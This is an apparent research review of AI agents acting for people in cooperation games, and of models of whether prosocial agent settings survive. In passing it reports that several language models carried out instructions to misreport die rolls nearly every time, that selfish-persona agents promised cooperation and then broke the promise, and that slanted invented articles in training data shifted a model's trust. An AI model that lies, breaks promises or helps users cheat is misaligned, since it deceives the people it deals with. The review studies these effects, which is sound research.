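*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a simulation in which people could either play for themselves or delegate to an agent. Picking a ready-made agent was the most beneficial choice over time. The outcome seemed to depend on the balance between fair, compensating and reciprocating strategies, so it matters whether people would keep programming compensating agents after months of paying for others, which a simulation can't establish.

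### Cooperation in four other games

More recent results are less favourable to delegation. In June 2026 Terrucha presented the first findings of a study with Nils Köbis that covers four games and several kinds of agent, according to their research centre in Germany, RC Trust (2026). Participants wrote rules for some agents, set goals for others, chose training data for a third kind, and wrote prompts for agents built on large language models. They played for themselves, had to delegate, or could choose whether to delegate. The full study is designed for 3,200 people.

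Delegation made people more generous in the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split a sum and the other has no say. It reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game (also called chicken) and the stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worst. RC Trust reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

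The participants also treated delegation as a way to make money. They were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves, and less likely if it had earned them less. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's players also seemed to learn from their earnings.

This habit could make the agents in a market more selfish even if nobody changed a setting. In the bargaining game from the start of this report, suppose half the agents deal fairly and half ruthlessly press every advantage, and they meet at random. The fair agents earn their users 35 on average, and the ruthless ones earn 50. If users expect to make 40 by bargaining for themselves, those with fair agents will stop delegating and those with ruthless agents will continue. Before long, nearly all the agents left in the market will be ruthless. The people who stopped using agents may still deal fairly when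 they bargain for themselves, so cooperation overall could fall much less than cooperation among agents.

The result for the dictator game is surprising given earlier research. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose a human agent to donate for them and tended to choose the agents who gave least. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people divided $10 with a recipient. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, even though it only passed on a payment code and made the experiment take longer. These people gave significantly less. Those who already planned to keep more may have been the ones who wanted an intermediary, whereas some of Terrucha and Köbis's participants had to delegate.

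### Rules, goals and dishonesty

How a person instructs an agent can matter more than whether they use one. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die in private ten times and report the results. Each report paid its value in cents, so reporting a six every time earned 60 cents, while honest reporting earned 35 on average. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported for themselves, and the rest used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

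| Who reported, and how | What the participant decided | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each report | 95% |
| A machine following rules | What to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Which of three sets of past reports to train it on | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Where to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

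Participants who gave the machine rules could cheat only by writing down the lie, for instance by telling it to report a six when the die showed a two. Those who used the dial could ask for profit without telling the machine to lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes people feel less bad about cheating, because they don't have to see themselves as having asked for it. A second study with 801 people found almost the same pattern when delegation was optional. About half chose to delegate, whichever kind of machine they were offered.

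The dial is the closest thing to an explicit value setting that researchers have tested. If a company gave users a slider from "fair" to "best price", they might choose far more selfish settings than if it asked them, "Should your agent tell buyers about known faults?" However, the die-roll task isn't a social dilemma, because the money came from the researchers, not another participant. People may feel worse about turning up a dial at the expense of a particular buyer.

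When people typed instructions, the results were closer to those from rules than to those from the dial. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a machine. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, although outside raters put the share at 40%. The participants didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans.

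When instructed to cheat fully, many of the human agents refused and reported honestly, despite a financial incentive to comply. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time. Warnings reduced compliance. The most effective was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, attached to the user's own instructions, but somebody would have to write such a ban for every task. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

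Human intermediaries have therefore acted as a check on selfish instructions. A salesperson might refuse a car dealer's instruction to hide a worn clutch, but an AI agent given the same instruction might not.

### What could explain the different results

The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) concludes that AI doesn't consistently erode or strengthen cooperation. The way people give instructions explains some of the variation. Participants in the collective-risk experiments specified their agents' behaviour in a table, while many of Terrucha and Köbis's participants could instead give theirs a goal, a dataset or a prompt. If vague instructions caused the fall in cooperation, the fall should be smaller or absent for the agents that followed rules. But vagueness alone doesn't explain why people became more generous in the dictator game, unless they used different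 agents in that game.

The dictator game differs from the other three because the recipient can't take advantage of the giver. In the others, a cooperative agent may meet one that defects, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that people wrongly expect artificial agents to contribute less than humans do. Someone with that expectation has good reason to defect in the stag hunt, and a conditional cooperator would defect in the prisoner's dilemma too. This explanation fits the snowdrift game less well, because the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so pessimism should have made self-interested players more cooperative. These players may have hoped that a stubborn agent would make the other side give way, as in Schelling's argument about delegates.

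Delegation reduced cooperation in the stag hunt, which is a coordination problem, although Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggested that delegation suits such problems particularly well. Delegation may instead help when people playing by hand would get angry with each other. In Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, agents raised contributions only in the version with three options, where anyone who wanted to pay less than a fair share had to pay nothing. With five options, a reluctant player could pay 1 unit, which the researchers suspect provoked the others less. In that version, groups playing by hand did very well, and agents had no advantage. If this explanation is right, delegation should do little for cooperation in a game that ends before anyone has been let down.

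An agent might therefore keep its user from overreacting to one rude buyer, because it follows the same instructions with the next buyer. But when the user reviews the settings, they may decide whether to change them based mostly on how much money the agent has made.

Average results also hide differences between users. In Terrucha and colleagues' experiment, members of the same group ended up with more unequal amounts when they used agents, and payoffs in the 2022 experiment also varied more with agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a marketplace experiment in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them, and the outcomes varied more than when humans negotiated directly. If users revise their settings according to what they earn, those whose considerate agents did worst will probably change them first, even while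 the average user is doing well.

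## Does a prosocial setting produce cooperation that others return?

Users who judge an agent by what it earns them will find a prosocial setting easier to keep if other people cooperate in return. That requires the agent to act on the setting in a real dilemma, and the other party to treat it better as a result.

### Free riding by language models

An instruction such as "be fair" doesn't specify what to do in every case, so the model's default behavior matters. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a public goods game in which each of four players gives everything or nothing and the pot doubles. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and ran each model 100 times.

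| Developer | Without reasoning | Gave | With reasoning | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% |

The reasoning model gave less often in every pair, but the developer mattered too. Claude with reasoning gave four times as often as DeepSeek-V3 without it. Li and Shirado also produced the drop within a single model, GPT-4o, which gave only 33% of the time when it first worked through 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one shorter example they included ensuring its self-interest. Some of the drop may therefore come from a selfish goal introduced during the reasoning, rather than from reasoning itself.

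Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found something similar over 15 rounds. Seven copies of a model played together, and in each round every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. A copy counted as a free rider if it gave 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens. Four models without reasoning never free-rode, while OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview did so 69% and 51% of the time. But a third reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode 7% of the time on its low reasoning setting, never on medium and 30% of the time on high. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini on high each come from a single run.

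Only o1-mini's contributions declined steadily over time, as the Zurich students' had, and o1-mini eventually gave nothing. Models without reasoning became more cooperative. o3-mini on low and medium reasoning effort gave roughly the same amount every round, while the contributions of the other two reasoning models repeatedly rose and fell.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four dilemmas that each model played once. They nearly always defected. Gemini did so whether its reasoning was on or off, so the gap Li and Shirado found had disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written-out reasoning.

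A simpler explanation is that they had instructed every model to maximise its own points. GPT-4o, which gave 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's game, free-rode about 80% of the time in theirs. The two games had different payoffs, and this time GPT-4o also reasoned before answering, but the instruction probably explains much of the change. If so, the experiment shows that recent models carry out a selfish setting very reliably, but it provides little evidence of what they do when their users haven't asked for one.

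Without such an instruction, recent models give different advice. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, asked two of them for advice on a public goods game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. Two users who each ask their agent to "do what's sensible" could therefore get opposite behaviour without knowing it.

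### What a prosocial instruction changes

Asking for cooperation works too, though less predictably. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a broadly described cooperative, fair or selfish persona before it played a prisoner's dilemma with people. The cooperative agents cooperated almost every time, the fair ones usually did and the selfish ones usually defected. Players could chat before choosing, and the selfish agents often agreed to cooperate and then defected. The researchers had asked all three kinds of agent to write persuasive messages but hadn't told any to break promises, so a user who picks a selfish setting may also get an agent that breaks promises.

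A personality description pushes models in the same direction. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026), three OpenAI models took a personality questionnaire and then played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against simple programs, with or without a reminder of their personality scores. All three scored high on agreeableness, the trait that most promoted cooperation. The reminder made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o more cooperative even towards programs that defected always or at random, so they earned fewer points against them. With the reminder, GPT-5 cooperated nearly all the time with programs that cooperated or reciprocated, but its behaviour towards one that always defected hardly changed. Sakai and colleagues conclude that such prompts bias behaviour without fully controlling it.

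Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, is even closer to a value setting. It describes how much weight a person puts on other people's outcomes compared with their own. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), models given a description of a social value orientation played the centipede game more like people do. In this game, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or to stop and take the larger share.

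The most detailed test of an instruction, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), used the collective-risk dilemma with the same rules as the 2022 experiment in which people delegated to software agents. It had six copies of a model play together and varied the chance that a group would lose its savings if it missed the target. It tested five models that companies might plausibly run as agents in large numbers, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. Some prompts stated no goal, while others told the model that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows how much of its 40 units each copy paid on average.

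| Model | No risk, no goal stated | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When there is no risk, paying helps nobody. Four of the five models paid anyway, so their apparent generosity in this game may be a habit of paying one's share. With the selfish goal, three of them largely stopped. But at a risk of 10%, Claude and Gemini went back to paying 20, even though players who keep everything earn far more on average than players who pay a fair share. A very cautious player might do that to avoid any chance of losing everything. In separate questions, though, both models mostly identified correctly which choice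 earned more.

Huynh and colleagues told Grok to act purely in its own interest, but it gave away nearly everything. The same instruction made GPT-5.6 Luna respond to the risk much as a self-interested player should. The researchers tried only one wording and didn't test an instruction to put the group first. Still, two companies' settings could have the same label and produce quite different behaviour.

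### Agents that respond to each other

In the earlier model of slow revision, an agent follows its user's instruction until the user changes it, but an agent that reacts to other agents can change its behavior without a new instruction. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds. In groups with two of each, 57.5% of the players gave at the start. GPT-4o then gave less and less, though nobody had told it to match the others. o1 gave somewhat more, but the share of players giving still ended below 50%. Groups of only GPT-4o kept giving at a very high rate and earned about five times as much as groups of only o1.

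If personal agents behave like this, cooperation between them can break down before any user changes a setting. When 5% of users revise their settings each month, that slow pace delays the decline only if agents act the same way however other agents behave. If agents adjust to each other after every deal, the population behaves as if every user reconsidered their setting every period.

Not every model adjusts in that way. Huynh and colleagues placed single copies of models among five scripted partners. Claude Haiku contributed about 15 units beside partners who always gave the maximum and 8 beside partners who gave nothing, a bit like a conditional cooperator. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen did the reverse. Luna contributed 4.5 units beside the generous partners and 8.5 beside the free riders, and Qwen contributed 20 and 30 respectively. These are imperfect tests of reciprocity, because generous partners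 reach the target alone and free riders make it unreachable. In both cases, a model has a reason to stop contributing that is unrelated to returning a favour.

An agent's memory can affect its cooperation as much as its partners do. *The Memory Curse* (2026) measures how often models cooperated in four dilemmas as they received longer records of past play. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when given one past round and 25% when given 80. Google's Gemma-3-12B stayed at about 100% throughout. An agent that keeps a year's record of its owner's dealings might therefore become less cooperative even if its setting doesn't change.

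Training text about people in general also affects how a model treats them. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports. In one set, people mostly used AI to help others, and in another they mostly used it to exploit others. The copies then played a trust game, in which a player with $10 can send some of it to a partner, the amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return.

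Copies trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to a person whose record showed high returns in ten earlier exchanges, but only $3.70 to someone with the same record whom the prompt described as a user of AI assistants. Copies trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 to both. So a good record led to much less trust in an AI user when the model had learned to expect exploitation from such users.

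Kumar and colleagues also had five agents share an exhaustible resource. When one agent had been trained on invented articles about exploitative users, the group exhausted the resource in all 15 runs. When one had instead been trained on articles about helpful users, the resource lasted the full year in 14 of 15 runs. The articles were much more one-sided than real reporting, but the models' beliefs shifted even when the exploitative articles made up only 1% of the training text. If users chose selfish settings and journalists wrote about it, the next generation of models might start out trusting people less.

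### How people respond

Atella-Suri and Kube tested whether AI changes cooperation among people who aren't using it. At the University of Bonn in April 2026, participants played a public goods game once, with the same 20 tokens and returns as in Zurich. The main comparison was between two groups who couldn't use AI. The 81 people in one group knew that nobody else could use it either, and the 80 in the other learned that some of the other participants might be using it.

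People who thought others might use AI gave an average of 7.39 tokens, 22% less than the 9.53 in the other group. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak, since it only just passes a one-sided test. The share of conditional cooperators was 80% when others might use AI and 73% when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so people apparently hadn't changed type. But they responded less strongly to what others gave, and they felt less close to group members who might use AI.

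They expected only slightly less from the others, 7.28 tokens instead of 7.79. The amount they thought others would consider appropriate fell more, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. People may have relaxed their standards because they thought nobody else would hold them to the old ones.

The same participants also played a game in which the group's return depends on the lowest effort any player puts in. Matching the others is in each player's own interest, as it is in a market where most agents ask to see an identity card. With AI, effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4, although Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted that AI would help because good advice should point everyone to the best outcome. Doubts about AI users might therefore hinder coordination settings as well as those that require a sacrifice.

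*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a personal agent than the Bonn experiment, where people still made all the decisions. ChatGPT decided for one player, who still received the winnings. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% of participants cooperated when the other person was deciding and 49% when ChatGPT was. Trust, fairness and coordination fell too. Participants rated the AI as less cooperative and less trustworthy than humans, and they cared less about an equal outcome when it was deciding.

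The drop disappeared when participants couldn't tell who had made the decision, even though they expected others to be delegating. People also delegated slightly more often when nobody could see it (41% versus 38%). A user who wants others to cooperate therefore has some reason to hide the agent, which would also hide the user's chosen setting.

Dvorak and colleagues also tested something like a value setting. Some participants answered seven either-or questions about themselves, including whether they leaned towards selfishness or altruism, and ChatGPT then made decisions as a person with those answers would. Everyone knew this, but the personalization did nothing to restore cooperation. Knowing that an agent follows its user's values reassures people only if they have reason to think those values are good.

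### A label that made no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no detectable difference in how much people contributed when they were told a group member was an AI rather than a human. In the study, 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three humans and one computer program, which was described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. Contributions fell gradually under both labels, from 40–50 tokens out of 100 to 30–40. What people gave depended on what they and their group had given before.

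By the study's estimate, the AI label lowered giving by at most about 4 tokens, or 9% of the average. This rules out an effect as large as the one in Bonn. The margin of error is probably too narrow, though, because the analysis treats members of the same group as if they had played independently.

The program's behaviour also had little effect on the other three players, who gave about the same whether the program in their group gave everything, matched the previous average or gave nothing. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell who had been generous.

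Little of an agent's generosity might come back, judging by a regression that Mutzner and colleagues report. Each extra token in the others' average contribution went with 0.14 more from a participant in the next round. If the program gives 100 tokens instead of nothing, the average that each human sees rises by 33, and each gives about 5 more. Because people also tend to repeat what they gave last time, the increase grows over several rounds to about 7 each, or 22 in all. Each player received 0.375 tokens for every token in the pot. Someone whose agent gave the 100 would therefore lose 62.5 directly and get back about 8 through other people's extra giving.

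### Fair agents and pushovers

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, people cooperated as much with fair AI agents as with human partners. They cooperated less with agents that always cooperated, and least with selfish ones. The 1,152 participants, all Chinese students, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before choosing. The main results were the same when participants didn't know whether their partners were human.

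The fair persona balanced its own interest against the common one, slightly favoring its own. Agents with this persona sometimes broke promises, mostly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome, and people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to a partner who is ready to cooperate but won't be taken advantage of. But participants had a new partner every round, so no particular agent could retaliate later. They must have been reacting to what they had learned about agents of that kind.

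Participants' expectations of one another may explain more. Those who met fair agents thought most others were cooperating with them. Those who met fully cooperative agents were split over whether others would reciprocate or take advantage. These beliefs were the strongest predictor of how much a person cooperated, but the researchers asked about them only at the end, so people may have inferred them from their own behaviour. The personas also wrote different messages, and fair agents reached more agreements than the others, so the experiment can't show that occasional broken promises help.

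The most prosocial setting may not be the one that draws the most cooperation from others. An agent selling a used car might earn more goodwill by mentioning a worn clutch but refusing an insulting offer than by accepting whatever a buyer proposes.

### Why the experiments disagree

An AI label probably matters most when people know nothing else. The people in Bonn and in the ChatGPT experiment knew little beyond the fact that AI might be involved, while those in the two ten-round experiments could see what happened and adjust.

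Dvorak and colleagues also asked each participant to decide for both a human partner and an AI, which encourages people to treat the two differently. Participants in the study by Mutzner and colleagues saw only one label, and humans were always the majority in their groups. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and others in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less. That situation will become more common as AI agents spread.

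Whether others return cooperation also depends on whether they can tell what a particular agent did. In the four-player game, a generous program's tokens were counted only as part of a total. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each person dealt with one agent, read its messages and saw its choice. Similarly, a car buyer can reward the seller who mentioned the clutch, for instance by paying promptly, but patients who find a free slot don't know whose agent left it.

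### Lower expectations and decay

In the decay model, a single loss of confidence doesn't change where contributions end up. If the starting average fell by 22%, as contributions did in Bonn, the average would still fall to 0.22, only sooner.

The weaker response to others could even slightly raise the level at which giving settles. When others gave nothing, participants in Bonn who thought AI might be involved gave about 0.75 tokens more than the other group, but their giving rose by 0.14 tokens less for each token that others gave. Applying these differences to the average rule from Zurich would raise the level at which giving settles from about 1.7 tokens to 2.4. This calculation combines two experiments, so it is weak evidence, but it shows why a flatter response lowers giving when others give a lot and can raise it when they give little.

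Lasting pessimism is more harmful. If people always believe that the average is 0.1 lower than it really is, the end point satisfies

*A* = 0.1 + 0.54 × (*A* − 0.1),

which gives 0.10, less than half of what it would be with accurate beliefs.

In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, participants saw their group's total after every round and did not stay pessimistic. Their median guess about others' giving was 40.8 tokens, and the true figure was 41.0. Users of personal agents don't see such a total, so their pessimism could last.

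## Would users with prosocial settings lose out to selfish users over time?

Prosocial settings could also disappear through imitation. If selfish settings earn their users more, and people tend to copy those who do well, selfish settings will spread. This can happen even if everyone sees other people accurately and nobody becomes discouraged the way conditional cooperators do when contributions to a public good decay.

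The argument that users with prosocial settings would lose out is based on natural selection, which *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applied to AI systems in general. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that selection needs: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Value settings easily meet the first two, since users choose different settings and anyone can copy an instruction word for word.

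For the third condition, Hendrycks argues that agents with weaker constraints do better because they have more options. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can obey the law whenever that is profitable, and break it on the few occasions when breaking it is profitable and nobody would notice. Competitors then copy the second company or lose business to it. Hendrycks calls such agents selfish because of what they do, regardless of their motives.

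The argument works well for an agent acting alone. But when two parties deal with each other, extra options can hurt the party that has them, because the other side takes them into account. A buyer who knows that the seller's agent may hide faults will offer less for the car. A constraint that the buyer can see might therefore earn the seller more than it costs. Ao and Wu model this case.

### An AI that cannot defect

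In Ao and Wu's model, two strangers meet at random and deal with each other once. Each picks either the "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or the unconstrained one. They see each other's choice before they act. They can't see whether the other is selfish or a conditional cooperator, though everyone knows how common the two types are. In the car sale, the seller might cooperate by disclosing the worn clutch, and the buyer by paying the agreed price instead of inventing a defect to get some of the money back.

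Ao and Wu illustrate the model with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and *b* = 3. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to a selfish person and 6 to a conditional cooperator. With these payoffs the threshold κ is one half, so without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Even then, everyone might defect because they expect others to. Below one half, everyone certainly defects and earns 1, so a population with 40% conditional cooperators behaves the same as one with none.

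The moral AI changes this by removing doubt. A conditional cooperator who meets one knows that it will cooperate, and prefers the 6 from cooperating to the 5 from exploiting it. Picking the moral AI therefore turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation with every like-minded person who has kept the unconstrained AI, a gain of 5. The price is that selfish partners exploit it, which leaves its user with 0 instead of 1. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators and nobody has adopted the moral AI yet, adopting it is worthwhile when

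5*x* > 1 − *x*,

which means when *x* is above one sixth.

Not every conditional cooperator adopts the moral AI. Two conditional cooperators who meet will cooperate if either has it, so a second moral AI adds nothing. If conditional cooperators are 40% of the population, adoption settles when 70% of them have the moral AI. The other 30% are 12% of the population, and the expected gain from getting them to cooperate (0.12 × 5) then equals the expected loss to selfish users (0.6 × 1).

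Selfish users could also use the moral AI to win the cooperation of that 12%. But they would earn 3 instead of 5 from each partner with a moral AI, and 0 instead of 1 from each selfish partner. At a share of 40%, they would average 1.2 with the moral AI and 2.12 with the unconstrained one. Ao and Wu prove that selfish users never pick the moral AI in this model, whatever the share. Conditional cooperators always have more reason to adopt it, because they value mutual cooperation more. If it ever attracted selfish users, every conditional cooperator would already have it, and selfish users would have nobody left to win over.

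### Good for everyone, and best for the selfish

The next table applies the model's formulas to several shares. Earnings are material payoffs only, so they exclude the extra satisfaction conditional cooperators get from mutual cooperation.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them with the moral AI | Their average earnings | Selfish users' average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
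| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| One sixth or less | None | 1 | 1 |

At 40%, both types earn more than the 1 they would get without the moral AI, but selfish users earn 0.81 more than conditional cooperators. Ao and Wu assume that the type that earns more becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and so does adoption of the moral AI, which Ao and Wu call "self-liquidating". The share stops falling at one sixth, where nobody uses the moral AI, everybody defects and both types earn the same.

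Without the moral AI, the share of people in this population who would cooperate if they could trust others would have stayed at 40%, and everybody would have defected. Behaviour and earnings end up the same with the moral AI, but that share falls to one sixth. People could cooperate without any AI if the share were 50%, so the moral AI leaves the population 33 percentage points short of that level instead of ten.

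A population with more than one half conditional cooperators could also lose some of them without AI, because selfish people can exploit them whenever they cooperate. Without AI, the decline would stop at one half, where cooperation ends.

Ao and Wu reach much the same result as Hendrycks for nearly the opposite reason. In their model, the constraint is valuable because it attracts cooperation, but it also lets selfish people identify whom they can exploit.

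The direction of the result doesn't depend on the invented numbers. A selfish user can always pick the same AI as a conditional cooperator and then defect whenever the AI allows it. Nobody can tell the two users apart, so others treat them the same way and the selfish user earns at least as much. Conditional cooperators can earn more only if something prevents this imitation, for example if other people can see a user's past dealings.

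### Hidden constraints, leaky constraints and refusals

Ao and Wu relax three assumptions in turn, starting with the assumption that people always see each other's AI. They suppose instead that each person sees the other's AI only with probability ρ. A constraint can't get the other person to cooperate if they don't see it, so the moral AI is less attractive. With the same payoffs, and if ρ is above one third, conditional cooperators stop using it when their share falls to 1/(6ρ). This threshold is one third if people see the other's AI half the time, compared with one sixth if they always see it.

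Poor visibility therefore protects conditional cooperators by making them stop cooperating sooner. If the model is right about selection, hiding users' settings might help conditional cooperators remain common, but it would reduce cooperation now.

In the second extension, the constraint sometimes fails and leaves the user free to defect. The other side can see that the user has a moral AI, but not whether it has failed. A small failure rate makes the moral AI more attractive, because its users still get others to cooperate and occasionally avoid being exploited. With a failure rate of 10%, conditional cooperators keep using it, and selection keeps reducing their share, until that share reaches about 15.5%. This is too close to one sixth for the difference to matter much.

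The third extension lets either side refuse to deal after seeing the other's AI. If a refused deal leaves both people with 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which everyone picks the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't have it. Even selfish users pick it, because nobody would deal with them if they used an unconstrained AI. Selection stops because everyone earns the same payoff of 3.

But the model has other equilibria, including the original outcome. Conditional cooperators with the moral AI who meet an unconstrained AI expect a utility of 1 from going ahead and 0.5 from refusing, so they accept the risk and selfish users keep their advantage.

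In a different equilibrium, all conditional cooperators use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone else, while selfish users deal with one another. With these payoffs, this can happen when conditional cooperators make up between one twelfth and one sixth of the population. At 10%, they turn down nine deals in ten and earn 0.75 on average, compared with 0.95 for selfish users. Without the right to refuse, nobody would use the moral AI at such shares and both types would earn the same, so having that right can leave conditional cooperators worse off. We can't tell from the model which equilibrium people would reach, so experiments on exclusion are a better guide.

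### Who meets whom

Random matching puts considerate users at a disadvantage because they meet selfish users as often as everyone else does. In small groups, some considerate users will have only considerate partners, and their success may lead others to copy them.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users, each with one of three language models and either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude. The models wrote strategies to suit each attitude and turned them into code, which played for the users. In each generation, every user took part in four games and then looked at one other user chosen at random. The better that other user had done, the more likely the first user was to copy their model and attitude. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible total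 (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective-risk dilemma | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues think that small groups help because some of them happen to consist entirely of Collective users, who do so well that others copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of Collective users. Large groups also made giving less rewarding in the public goods game, because each unit given returned only 0.03 to the giver instead of 0.5.

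Users in the simulation copied both a model and an attitude. In groups of 64, 65% of users ended up with a Selfish GPT-5.4 Mini in the public goods game, and 80% did in the collective-risk dilemma. The choice of model mattered because groups made up entirely of Selfish Gemini agents still did well in the public goods game, while groups of Selfish GPT agents earned close to the minimum.

Huynh and colleagues simulated selection among five real models, using the payoffs the models had earned in the collective-risk dilemma. They kept the group size at six and varied how many other agents each agent could copy. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which contributed the least. With a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. But when the population had more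 than about seven or eight agents, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed exactly its fair share.

Within any one group, whoever contributes least ends up with the most, even if the group misses its target as a result. Comparing many groups shows that groups with a Qwen agent tend to fail. So if a block of flats shares a battery, residents who look only at their neighbours will copy the stingiest agent in the building, while residents who also look at other buildings might copy an agent that contributes its share. The wider comparison helps only when stinginess also leaves the stingy agent worse off. At low risk, where reaching the target wasn't worth contributing for, Qwen won under both kinds of comparison.

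Networks also let cooperators deal mainly with each other. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which people play with their neighbours in a network and copy neighbours who do well. Bots were placed at random in the network, and some of them cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors. In the main example, everyone had four neighbours, and a person who helped gave up 2 for every 7 that the other person gained. By the paper's formula, defectors would be more common in the long run without bots, but cooperators would be more common once about 5% of the network were bots of this kind.

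Bots that did nothing also helped, because they reduced contact between cooperators and defectors, but only once they made up about 17% of the network. Cooperation peaked when the share of bots was somewhere between 40% and 50%, and beyond that they kept cooperators apart from each other. Fu and colleagues derived these results for very weak selection, where earnings barely influence whom people copy, so they may not carry over to a competitive market.

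### Would people copy whoever earns more?

Ao and Wu treat a person's values as fixed during each deal and assume that material success determines which values spread. The second assumption makes most sense for businesses. A used-car dealer whose agent gives away too much may close, and a tougher dealer may take over the site. The link is much weaker for private individuals. Someone who sells a car every six years gets nearly all their income elsewhere, so even a large difference in what agents earn would barely affect how well off they are.

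People don't always imitate success, either. Mao and colleagues' resilient cooperators kept cooperating for a month although they earned less than the others.

Users' settings could change much faster than their values. Earnings influenced whether people in Terrucha and Köbis's study delegated again, and users might copy a profitable instruction just as readily without becoming selfish. The decline would then be easier to reverse than the one in Ao and Wu's model, because a conditional cooperator who has copied a ruthless setting may go back to a fair one when others do, while a selfish person has no reason to.

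The model also leaves out reputation. Its conditional cooperators treat all users of the unconstrained AI alike, because they know nothing about anyone's past. If they could look up a dealer's record, a dealer who exploited a moral AI would lose partners later. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes models in which agents that favour people with good reputations can trigger large-scale cooperation. But one-off sales between private individuals leave little record.

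Finally, everyone in the model actively chooses an AI, although many real users would keep the default. Suppose the moral AI is the default and half of each type never change it, while the rest choose as before. When conditional cooperators are 40% of the population, they earn about 2.13 on average, up from 1.31 when everyone chooses, and selfish users earn about 2.83, up from 2.12. But the gap shrinks only from 0.81 to 0.70, because the selfish users who do change the setting find more moral AIs to exploit.

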